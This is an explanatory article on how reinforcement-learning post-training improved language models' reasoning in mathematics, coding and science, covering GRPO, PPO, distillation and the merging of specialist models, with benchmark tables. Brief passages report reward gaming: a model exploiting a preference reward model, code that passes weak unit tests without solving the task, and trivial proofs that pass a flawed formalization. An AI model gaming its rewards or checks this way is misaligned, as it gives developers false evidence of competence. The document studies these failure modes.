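# How reasoning post-training raised the performance of frontier AI models in mathematics, coding and science

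## What reasoning post-training is and where it came from

Reasoning post-training is a stage in which developers train a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. The main method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and the training software adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. When the check is mechanical, such as comparing a number with a known answer or running code against tests, people in the field call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and the checker a verifier. OpenAI made the approach famous in September 2024 with its o1 model. A year later, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers of all the major general-purpose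 models were using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning.

### How developers build a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks roughly the size of a syllable or a short word. "Unhappiness" might become "un", "happi" and "ness". In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text and code. After "The capital of France is", for example, it should give "Paris" a high probability. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Given an exam question, it may reply with another exam question, because on an exam paper one question often follows another.

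Developers track pretraining with log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. They take the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a text kept out of the training data, and average the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. Suppose the text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The losses are 0.69 and 2.08, and the average is 1.39, the same as for a model choosing blindly among four equally likely tokens. A lower loss is better, and it falls predictably as models get bigger. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that the loss of OpenAI's programming model Codex on unseen Python code fell as the −0.13 power of its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), so ten times the parameters meant a loss about 26% lower. This regularity helps developers plan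 training runs, but the loss doesn't measure how many exam problems a model can solve.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and two of its methods predate reasoning post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples. For instance, a person writes a good summary of an article, and the model trains to predict that summary token by token. In learning from human preferences, people compare answers instead of writing them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI combined the two methods in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Their team of 40 contractors wrote example answers for much of a set of about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the set. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for a second set of 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a separate reward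 model to predict which output a person would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

This kind of reward measures what raters like, which is a weakness in mathematics because raters can like a fluent wrong proof about as much as a correct one.

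### Benchmarks and what a score means

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of scoring. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released alongside Codex, has 164 short programming problems, each with its own tests. The simplest score is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. On HumanEval, Codex had a pass@1 of 28.8% and a pass@100 of 70.2%.

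To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 attempts at each problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The pass@k estimate is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, include at least one success. With 10 attempts, 2 of them right, and k = 5, it is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The shortcut of treating the success rate as exactly 20% and computing 1 − 0.8⁵ is biased, and gives 0.67 here.

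A high pass@k is useful only if there is a way to pick out a correct answer. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems in one attempt and 77.5% within 100. The researchers also tried choosing one of the 100 attempts without running the tests, by taking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. This solved 44.5% of the problems, so most of the apparent gain depended on using the tests to find a correct answer.

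Another way to choose is majority voting, which means sampling many solutions and submitting the most common answer. According to slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, voting raised the score of Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, from 33.6% to 50.3% on one benchmark, with the gains leveling off well before 100 samples. Voting and writing longer solutions both use more inference compute, the computation used each time a model runs rather than to train it. A 10,000-token solution takes at least 100 times as much computation to produce as a 100-token one.

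Claims about reasoning models are based mostly on tests of contest mathematics, graduate science questions and the repair of real software. The standard collection for contest mathematics is MATH, introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). It has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, graded from level 1 to level 5, and a program checks only the final answer. Six university students who tried 20 of the problems in an hour, calculating by hand, scored between 40% and 90%. The two who scored 90% were a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and another strong contestant. When Epoch AI (2024), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, opened its public benchmarking hub, it used only the level 5 problems from MATH.

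Questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are at level 5. The exam has 15 questions and lasts three hours. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which runs it, invites roughly the top few percent of entrants in two earlier contests. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model is very unlikely to guess correctly and a verifier can check answers easily. The drawback is the small number of questions. Each is worth 6.7 percentage points, so a model whose score rises from 60% to 67% on one exam has solved only one more problem.

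GPQA is the usual test for science. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists so that a web search won't settle them. Skilled people from other fields got 34% after more than half an hour each online, and people with or working towards a PhD in the right field got 65%. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. Because of that selection, the 65% is not a fair human baseline for Diamond, although some people use it as one. Each question has four options, so a model that can work out a third of the questions and guesses the rest will score about 50%. Formatting errors can also lower a score. On Epoch AI's hub, a model gets no credit for an answer that isn't in the required form, and some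 models have scored below chance as a result.

The recurring benchmark for software is SWE-bench Verified. The model receives the code of an existing open-source project and a description of a real bug, and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. A score of 50% means that half the repairs passed the tests, though a repair that passes may still not be a good one.

### From worked examples to o1

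In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues tested language models on the mathematics benchmark MATH, and the models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Asking the models to write out a solution before answering lowered their scores. Extrapolating from the effect of model size, Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that a score of 40% would take about 10³⁵ parameters. Nobody could build a model that large, so they concluded that the field needed new algorithms.

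Within a year, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) described a useful technique that required no training. It puts a few worked examples before the question. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The solution first works out that the cans hold six balls, then adds five to get 11. The model then answers the new question in the same way, writing out its own intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving the answer. With eight such examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model set a new record on a benchmark of grade-school word problems.

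In one control experiment, Wei and colleagues had models print a row of dots in place of the reasoning, to test whether extra computation alone would help. It didn't. In another, they moved the reasoning to after the answer, to test whether it merely helped the model recall what it knew, and that didn't help either. The improvement seemed to come from working through the steps before answering. But only models of around 100 billion parameters benefited. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly.

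Prompting doesn't change the model itself, so the next step was to train on the reasoning. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) found a way to do this without paying people to write the reasoning. Their model, with 6 billion parameters, wrote out reasoning and an answer for every question in a training set. They checked only the answers, discarded the attempts that got them wrong, and fine-tuned the original model on the rest. They then repeated the process with the improved model. The model scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times larger that other researchers had fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

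This is already close to reinforcement learning, as Zelikman and colleagues pointed out. Give each attempt a reward of 1 if its answer ŷ matches the correct answer y, and 0 otherwise. The adjustment to the model that most quickly raises its total expected reward J is then

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

where x is the question, r̂ the reasoning, and p the probability that the model gives to that reasoning and answer. A wrong attempt multiplies its own term by zero and drops out of the sum, just as if someone had deleted it before fine-tuning. The formula also exposes the method's weak point: a problem that the model never solves contributes nothing, so the loop eventually stalls. The *STaR* remedy was to give the model the correct answer to a failed problem, let it reason towards that answer, and then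 train on the result as though there had been no hint.

Telling models such as the original GPT-4 to think for longer had limited value because longer chains of thought brought sharply diminishing returns, as Epoch AI later explained in a primer. Reinforcement learning was needed to make the extra length useful.

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced that it had done this. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) included two graphs showing that o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME rose with the computation used for reinforcement learning and with the computation used for thinking during the test. Both graphs plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step to the right multiplies it by the same factor. If doubling the computation adds five points, adding another five requires doubling it again. Even so, developers who had mostly relied on bigger pretraining runs now had two more things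 to scale. Scores also became harder to compare, because a result now depended on how long the model had been allowed to think. OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum thinking setting unless it stated otherwise.

The scores below come from the same announcement. GPT-4o was OpenAI's existing general model, and o1-preview was an early version of o1.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
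| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH, pass@1 | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, pass@1 | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| – physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| – chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| – biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |

On AIME, o1 scored about 74% at pass@1, 65 points above GPT-4o's 9.3%. OpenAI's own text puts GPT-4o at 12%, which reduces the gain to 62 points. With 1,000 samples and a trained scoring function to choose among them, o1 reached 93%. None of these figures isolates the effect of the training, since o1 also reasoned at far greater length than GPT-4o. The gains varied by subject, from 33 points in physics to under 8 in biology, plausibly because physics questions more often require a long calculation and biology questions more often depend on knowing a fact. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for coding, data analysis and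 mathematics, but not for some ordinary writing tasks.

OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought from users and did not explain how it had trained the model. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model and a detailed paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which showed outsiders how to train such a model. In the paper's central experiment, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, rewarding correct final answers and tidy formatting. This raised pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward for a correct answer is essentially the one in the formula above.

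### The position in December 2026

The tests that made o1 famous are now largely too easy for frontier models. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026, and the company has stopped running the benchmark on new models. Reasoning post-training has also grown from an add-on to the largest use of computation. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites an estimate that post-training takes 55% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computation in the last quarter of 2026, up from 5% in early 2024, while pretraining has fallen from 67% to 7%.

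To judge a claim that such training improved a model by a given amount, a reader first needs to know which problems the developers chose, how they rewarded success, and how much computation they spent. The reader then needs to know how the gain was measured, including the benchmark, the number of attempts and the thinking time. The next step is to work out what caused the gain. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of it, because a new model usually also has a different base model, more inference compute and better surrounding software. Only then does it make sense to ask what the gain means for biological risk, cyber attack and defence, or people's jobs, where tasks seldom have answers that can be checked against a key.

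## Running the training loop

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) repeats one cycle thousands of times. The training software draws a problem and has the model attempt it several times. Each attempt, including all its reasoning, is called a rollout, and the rollouts on one problem form a group. The verifier scores each rollout, and the software then calculates the rollout's advantage, which measures how far its score is above or below the group's average. The software uses these advantages to adjust the model's parameters, and the adjusted model makes the attempts in the next cycle.

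DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, illustrates the scale of the training loop. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the work published in *Nature*, lists the settings. Each update used 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems, or 512 in total, and the run lasted 10,400 updates, which makes about 5.3 million rollouts. Each rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long for most of the run and up to 65,536 near the end. To save time, the software sampled 8,192 rollouts at once and spread them over 16 updates. By the last of these updates, the model had changed 15 times since it generated the rollouts it was learning from. Much of the mathematics below is meant to handle this difference between the current model and the one that generated the rollouts.

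### Turning scores into advantages

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout with the rest of its group. If rollout i earns a reward R_i, and the rewards of the whole group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and gets 2 right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the two successes and lowers that of the six failures. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the rarer outcome gets the stronger push:

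| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, each reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from the group, even though the group used as much compute as any other, or more if the rollouts were long failures.

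This makes the difficulty of the problems important. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts will contain no success in 85% of cases. At a success rate of 10% the figure is 19%, and at 50% it is close to zero. Very easy problems also waste computation, because often every rollout in the group succeeds, and a problem that is useful early in training can become too easy later. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's progress on the MATH benchmark fits this pattern. According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90–95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90%.

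In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of dealing with useless groups. The first leaves groups whose attempts are all right or all wrong out of the update. The second permanently drops a problem once the model has solved it in at least 90% of attempts. Both raised the level at which performance eventually flattened out. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, instead keeps drawing new problems until the batch is full of mixed groups.

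When problems are too hard for a model, developers can give it hints. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to break problems into sub-questions, and rewarded it when a solver that saw the sub-questions got at least one attempt right. When the main model's average reward on a problem fell below a threshold, they had it try again with the sub-questions, then trained it to write the correct solutions without them. STaR similarly showed the model the answer to a problem it had failed.

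### Updating the model

Papers on reinforcement learning call the model in training the policy and write it as π. GRPO adjusts the policy to increase the following quantity, given here in the token-by-token form used in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026):

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})\right]$$

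$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q,\, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{old}(o_{i,t} \mid q,\, o_{i,<t})}$$

- θ stands for the model's parameters, and π_θ for the model as it is now.
- π_old is the model as it was when it wrote the rollouts.
- 𝔼 is an average over problems q and over the rollouts that π_old writes for them.
- G is the number of rollouts in the group, o_i is the i-th of them, and |o_i| is its length in tokens.
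- o_{i,t} is token number t of that rollout, and o_{i,<t} is everything before it.
- ρ is the ratio between the probability that the current model gives a token and the probability that the old model gave it.
- A_i is the advantage from the previous formula. Every token in a rollout gets the same one.
- ε sets how far the ratio may move before clipping begins.
- π_ref is a frozen reference model, D_KL measures how far the current model has drifted from it, and β is the weight of that penalty.

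Without the clipping and the penalty, this objective would simply make the tokens of good rollouts more probable and those of bad rollouts less probable. Clipping limits how much the model can change in response to one batch of samples. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token in a rollout with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.30 when the model generated it. When training has raised that probability to 0.36, the ratio reaches 1.2 and the clipped term stops growing, so it no longer raises the token's probability. If the advantage is negative, the term stops lowering the probability once it has fallen to 0.24. The next batch uses the updated probabilities as its baseline, so the model can still change a lot over a whole run.

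Guo and colleagues explain that a low ε cuts many tokens out of the update and hurts performance, while a high ε can make training unstable. They set it to 10 for the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, so a token's probability could grow elevenfold before clipping began. Because the lower limit was below zero, clipping never limited how far the probabilities of tokens in failed rollouts could fall.

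The other safeguard is the drift penalty. GRPO estimates drift at each token as x − ln x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the current model has doubled a token's probability, x is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19. With DeepSeek's β of 0.001, the penalty is 0.0002, far smaller than an advantage of 1.73. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy every 400 updates, so the penalty discouraged sudden changes more than distance from the starting point. DAPO has no drift penalty, and neither does the recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend.

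### How PPO differs

The older method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used to train GPT-3 on human preferences. PPO has the same clipping but gets its advantages from a second trained network, the value model, which predicts the final reward from a partly written answer. If the prediction is 0.2 after one line of a solution and 0.7 after the next, the second line gets credit for the increase. GRPO can't distinguish between lines this way, so if a rollout makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, GRPO reinforces the mistake along with everything else. Only averaging over many rollouts corrects this.

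In principle, then, PPO should learn more from each rollout. But the value model is usually about as large as the policy, which adds a lot of memory and computation, and its task is very difficult when answers are long. According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, a reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so it is hard to predict from the first half of an answer whether the end will be right. PPO also usually subtracts the drift penalty from the reward at each token, so longer answers build up a larger total penalty, which may discourage the long reasoning that developers want.

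DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH with a small model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when its λ setting was 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, but came close when λ was 1.0. λ controls how much the advantages depend on the value model's intermediate predictions. At 1.0, each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction at that token. So PPO did best when it relied least on the value model, the feature that distinguishes it from GRPO. The comparison covered only one small model and one benchmark, and the case for GRPO is mainly that it takes less compute and needs less tuning.

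### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token. Of its 671 billion parameters, 37 billion are active at a time. The model was prompted to put its reasoning and its answer between separate markers. The rewards for correctness and for format had equal weight, and neither depended on the quality of the reasoning.

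During training, the model's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (86.7% with majority voting). Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although training did not reward length. DeepSeek's researchers counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" in the model's reasoning and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after 8,000.

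Guo and colleagues present this growth as the model's own discovery, which seems fair for most of the run. The late jump also has a more ordinary explanation. At update 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum rollout length, and both answer length and accuracy jumped at that point. A rollout that hits the limit before giving an answer gets no reward for correctness, so under the old limit, long attempts that were heading toward a correct answer had probably been going unrewarded.

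The finished model was awkward to use. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions, which had played no part in its training. DeepSeek therefore built the released model, DeepSeek-R1, in four stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning of the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The result was a checkpoint called Dev1.
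2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an added reward for the share of words in the right language. This gave Dev2.
3. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, again starting from the base model, on about 800,000 examples. These included correct solutions sampled from the model and material on other subjects. This gave Dev3.
4. A final 1,700 updates of reinforcement learning on a mixture of reasoning and general tasks. A reward model trained on preferences took part only in the last 400, because the researchers found that with more the model began to exploit it.

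The table shows some of the scores that Guo and colleagues report for each stage. LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses another model to judge which of two answers is better.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
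| GPQA Diamond, pass@1 | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The extra stages added less than two points on AIME and lowered the GPQA score by more than four. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, the final model scored 78.8%, below R1-Zero's 88.1%. DeepSeek mostly gained usability, along with a large improvement in contest programming. Crediting reinforcement learning with the whole difference between the base model and the finished R1 is roughly right for AIME but quite wrong for AlpacaEval, where much of the gain came from supervised examples and a preference model.

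### Distillation

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples it had generated with R1 to fine-tune much smaller models. Training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher) is called distillation. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3%.

DeepSeek tested whether reinforcement learning alone could improve a small model as much as distillation, which here meant fine-tuning the model on R1's output. After more than 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 72.6% after distillation with no reinforcement learning. The distilled model also scored higher on GPQA Diamond (62.1% to 55.0%) and LiveCodeBench (57.2% to 40.2%).

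The gap arises partly because a weak model seldom solves hard problems, so most of its groups of attempts at them are all wrong and provide no training signal. When it does succeed, it receives a single reward for thousands of tokens. A worked solution from a strong teacher model provides a target for every token, even on problems the weak model would never have solved.

Distillation is therefore the better choice when the student is small and a much stronger teacher already exists, but a fair comparison of costs would include training the teacher. A student also struggles to surpass a teacher it imitates, so a laboratory that already has the strongest model needs reinforcement learning to go further. The two methods work well together. DeepSeek left reinforcement learning out of its distilled models to show what distillation could do alone, and expected that adding it would improve them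 substantially.

### The recipe of 2026: train specialists, then merge them

Developers want one model that is good at mathematics, programming, web research and conversation. Training on everything at once tends to make the model worse in one area as it improves in another. Training on one area after another makes it forget what it learned earlier. To avoid these problems, developers now train many specialist models and merge them into one, which Lambert describes as the biggest change to post-training recipes in years.

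The Chinese company Xiaomi introduced the method with a 309-billion-parameter model, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages. Supervised fine-tuning first produces a general model. Separate reinforcement learning runs, each with its own rewards, then turn copies of it into specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and search. Finally, the general model learns from the specialists in a process called multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

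"On-policy" means that the student writes the text. In ordinary distillation the student studies the teacher's polished solutions, and when it later makes a mistake of its own, it is in a situation that it never met in training. Here the student attempts the problem itself. The software passes the attempt to the specialist for that subject, which works out what probability it would have given each token. The advantage of a token is

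$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{teacher}(o_t \mid q,\, o_{<t})}{\pi_{student}(o_t \mid q,\, o_{<t})}$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.9, the advantage is +0.59. If the teacher would have given it 0.1, the advantage is −1.61. A wrong step in an otherwise good solution now gets its own negative advantage, which GRPO could not provide. Xiaomi adds the ordinary GRPO advantage so that the student also learns from whether its answer was right.

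The results for MiMo-V2-Flash are good but uneven:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student slightly outperformed its teachers in mathematics and contest programming. In web research it achieved only about a third of the available gain, and in creative writing, where its teacher was an earlier version of itself, it got worse. The report's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain is therefore overstated.

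*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Xiaomi researchers, tested whether merging specialist models works better than training one model on everything together. The tests used one 30-billion-parameter model and covered mathematics, instruction following and software repair. On a scale where 0 is the student before merging and 1 is the level of the specialists, on-policy distillation scored 0.94, reinforcement learning on a mixture of all three subjects 0.88, fine-tuning on the specialists' written solutions 0.82, and training on the subjects in sequence 0.78. Simply averaging the specialists' parameters scored 0.33, though a more careful way of combining them reached 0.86.

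On-policy distillation scored only one to three points higher than mixed training on three of the five benchmarks, and lower on the other two. The stronger arguments for it are practical. In instruction following and software repair, it plateaued after about 25,000 to 30,000 samples per subject, compared with 150,000 or more for mixed training, although training the specialists had already used additional samples. Separate teams can also work on separate specialists, and if one run fails, the others can continue.

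Other developers have adopted the approach. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely with on-policy distillation. It trains each specialist by supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, and varies the length penalty to make separate versions for short, long and very long reasoning. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used more than ten teachers. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists, and *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes merging four. Extra teachers add little computation because each rollout goes to only one of them. Lambert lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among the models trained this way.

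This recipe makes it harder to credit a gain to a particular stage, because the final model's score in mathematics depends on reinforcement learning on a different copy of the model, distillation from that copy, and perhaps further reinforcement learning.

### How a run goes wrong

Reinforcement learning makes successful answers more probable, and if this goes too far, the model writes nearly the same answer every time. The answers in each group are then all right or all wrong, and learning stops. Developers watch for this by tracking entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's next token is. Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when the split is 99% to 1%. A rapid fall in entropy early in a run, called entropy collapse, is a bad sign.

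Clipping contributes to the problem. With ε at 0.2, it lets a token with a probability of 1% rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can reach 100%. Unusual ideas therefore become more likely only slowly, even when they work. DAPO raises the upper limit, typically to 0.28, and leaves the lower one at 0.2. Khatri and colleagues describe this as a widespread default for keeping answers varied. Hard problems may also contribute, as Chen and colleagues argue that a model that fails repeatedly becomes conservative and explores less.

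Answers can also get longer without getting better. In its early experiments, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers grew longer and more repetitive, but their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did benefit. Size may not be the only factor, because DeepSeek later trained a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics that scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Because longer answers don't prove that a model is learning to reason, a developer should plot answer length next to accuracy on problems outside the training set.

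Part of the lengthening can come from the GRPO formula, which divides each rollout's contribution by its length. A failed answer of 10,000 tokens gets the same total penalty as a failed answer of 1,000, so each of its tokens is penalized a tenth as much, and training discourages long failures less. DAPO removes this effect by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group. Khatri and colleagues control length more directly. When the reasoning reaches its length limit, their software inserts a statement that time is up, and the model has to answer.

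Some training runs improve for days and then collapse. Khatri and colleagues kept their first comparisons to about 4,000 GPU-hours because some settings became unstable beyond that. They got better results when they replaced ordinary clipping, which drops some tokens from the update, with a rule called CISPO, which keeps every token but limits its weight. In their full recipe the two rules reached about the same performance, but CISPO needed less computation and was less sensitive to the exact limit. They also repeated one run three times and found that the projected final pass rate varied by about two percentage points either way, so a one-point improvement from a single run could easily be luck.

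The least visible fault is a mismatch between two programs. Developers usually generate rollouts with one, built for speed, and update the parameters with the other. The programs round numbers differently, so the same model gives slightly different probabilities in each, and the ratio ρ is wrong before training has changed anything. Developers can check for this by computing ρ before the first update on a fresh batch, when it should be exactly 1. Khatri and colleagues found that using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, in both programs, raised the projected final pass rate from 52% to 61%. With the rest of their recipe in place, the fix hardly mattered for an 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model.

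Mixture-of-experts models are especially vulnerable to differences between the sampling and training programs, because a rounding difference can send the same token to different sub-networks in each. For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi records which sub-networks handled each token during sampling and uses the same ones in the update. During distillation, it also discards any token for which the two programs' results still differ too much.

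## Choosing tasks and rewards

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt, and a large run can make millions of them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run produced about 5.3 million. At five minutes each, one person would need more than 200 years of full-time work to mark them all. A program can compare a number with an answer key almost instantly. Fast automatic checking is the main reason developers started with mathematics and code. Contests publish their answers and programmers already write tests for their own software, so developers had a large stock of ready-made problems that programs could check.

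### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier compares the model's final answer with a stored one. Developers use it for contest mathematics and multiple-choice science. It only works for questions with short answers, and it must recognize equivalent formats, so that it doesn't reject 0.5 when the stored answer is 1/2. It also doesn't check the model's reasoning. A blind guess on a four-option question is right one time in four, and when it is, training reinforces any bad reasoning that came before it.

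For code, the verifier runs the program against unit tests, which each give it an input and compare its output with the correct one. This takes more resources, because someone has to write the tests and every rollout needs its own isolated copy of the software. Tests also cover only the cases their author thought of. If the only test for a sorting task is whether [3, 1, 2] comes back as [1, 2, 3], a program that always returns [1, 2, 3] will pass. Tests can also reject correct programs, for instance by requiring a function name that wasn't in the task description. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, expect such errors to get worse on harder problems, where tests are sparse and models increasingly write the tests.

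A formal proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. It is the strictest verifier available, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. If an error in translating a theorem into formal language adds the assumption that a number is both even and odd, anything follows from it, and a one-line proof of a hard theorem will pass. Translation also takes the most effort, because most mathematics exists only in ordinary prose. Google DeepMind used Lean as the verifier when training AlphaProof, part of the system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

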